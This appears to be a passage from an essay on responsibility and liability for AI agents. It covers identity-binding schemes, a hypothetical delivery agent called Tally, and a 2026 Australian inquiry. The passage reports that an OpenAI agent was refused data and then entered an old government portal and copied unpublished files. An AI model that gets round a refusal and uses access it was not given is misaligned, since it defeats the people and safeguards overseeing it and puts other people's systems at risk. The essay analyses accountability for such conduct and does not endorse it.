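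The result could be different if Tally had reviewed its own records after the accident, concluded that speed hadn't been worth the risk, and asked for training to make that conclusion last. The new weights might be the same, but the change would have come from Tally's own judgment, and Tally could explain it to Noor much as the reformed Mara can explain hers to her colleague. But engineers could also train an agent to request whatever changes they planned to make, so its consent would mean something only if it could also have refused.

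Retraining Tally might offer Noor one of the remedies on Cranefield and Oren's list, a guarantee that the same thing won't happen again. But it could also destroy evidence. Once Tally no longer puts speed first, it may be unable to reconstruct why it gave the assurance, and its explanation could be only a plausible guess. The company should keep the old weights and the logs so that someone can answer Noor properly.

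### Who answers now

At present, people and companies answer for AI agents. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare two models of liability. In the first, the agent itself is liable, which would imply legal personhood. In the second, every agent is bound to a human or an organization. They argue that only the second is feasible now, because AI is not a legal subject and the law of agency attributes an agent's actions to the principal it acts for.

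They built a prototype of such a binding. The owner first proves her identity to the agent with biometric data, such as her face or fingerprint. She then registers the agent on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can easily alter, with a link to her verified identity. When the agent buys a laptop from a stranger, for example, it supplies a cryptographic proof that it is running the registered program and has her permission for the task. The seller can check the proof without seeing the program's private details.

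The scheme treats the program as the agent's identity. An exact copy or a resumed program would match the registered one, but an improved program would not match until its owner registered the new version. A match shows likeness rather than numerical identity, so it would be a poor guide to who made a promise. But the scheme doesn't need a good theory of the agent's persistence, because the owner is the party that has to persist. Its weakness is that proving who owned the agent and which program ran does little to show whether the owner could have foreseen what the agent did.

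An incident in Australia shows how much can depend on the people behind an agent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines asked for certain data and was refused, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). It then got into an old portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance system Medicare, and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. The government believes that the agent reached no personal data. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and reported it on 10 September, by email to a general address for reporting security flaws.

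On 6 October, a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. "I want to begin with an apology," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon explained the delay by saying the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned to inform people even with only partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

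Kwon gave an account and took questions, the first two phases Cranefield and Oren describe. His reported answers explained the company's delay much better than they explained why the agent had gone around a refusal. He called the breach accidental, which may fairly describe what OpenAI intended, but the agent didn't enter the portal while trying to do something else. The hearing could have gone the same way if OpenAI had retrained or deleted the model since June, because the company would still have been there to answer.

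The third phase has so far brought no penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a November report from a news aggregator, says the agent broke no current law and OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The government has since accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting of such incidents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that a new regulator will be able to impose sanctions under legislation planned for next year. The government is also considering a criminal offense of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. A court could convict a company of that offense without deciding whether the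 system had a mind, because the company would be answering for its own omission.

### Whether a responsible agent would shield its makers

Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was loaded, HeadTopics reports. He compares the agent to a gun, and responsibility for a gun stays with the people who make, sell and fire it. If the law treated the agent as responsible, the people who make, sell and use it might try to shift some of their responsibility onto it.

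Suppose the company gave Tally a fund of 500 euros instead of 20,000, and the law let Noor claim from nobody else. She would lose 3,500 euros, and the company would keep what it had earned from fast deliveries. Tally would shield the company from liability, as a shell company does. The company could also shift blame to Tally. Kwon apologized for OpenAI's conduct, but if AI agents were officially responsible, an executive might instead say that the agent at fault had acted against instructions and had since been retrained.

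But one party's responsibility doesn't have to shrink when another's grows. If the workshop's owner had ignored warnings about his ledgers, he would be partly to blame for the missing 12,000 euros, and Mara would be no less to blame for the cover-up. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller similarly accept that programmers have limited control over systems that learn, but deny that this frees programmers from all responsibility. A legislator who gave Tally obligations of its own could still make the company pay whatever the fund doesn't cover.

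With that safeguard, Noor would gain little from Tally's obligations as long as she could find the company and it could pay. Such obligations would matter much more if an agent had no owner, or if its owner had disappeared, because a binding scheme would leave her with nobody to claim from. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* recommends giving an agent obligations like a ship's in that case. But if a company's liability ended whenever its agent became ownerless, the company would have a reason to abandon any agent that was running up debts. To prevent that, the law would have to keep the last owner liable for what the agent did before the company abandoned it, and probably for some time afterwards.
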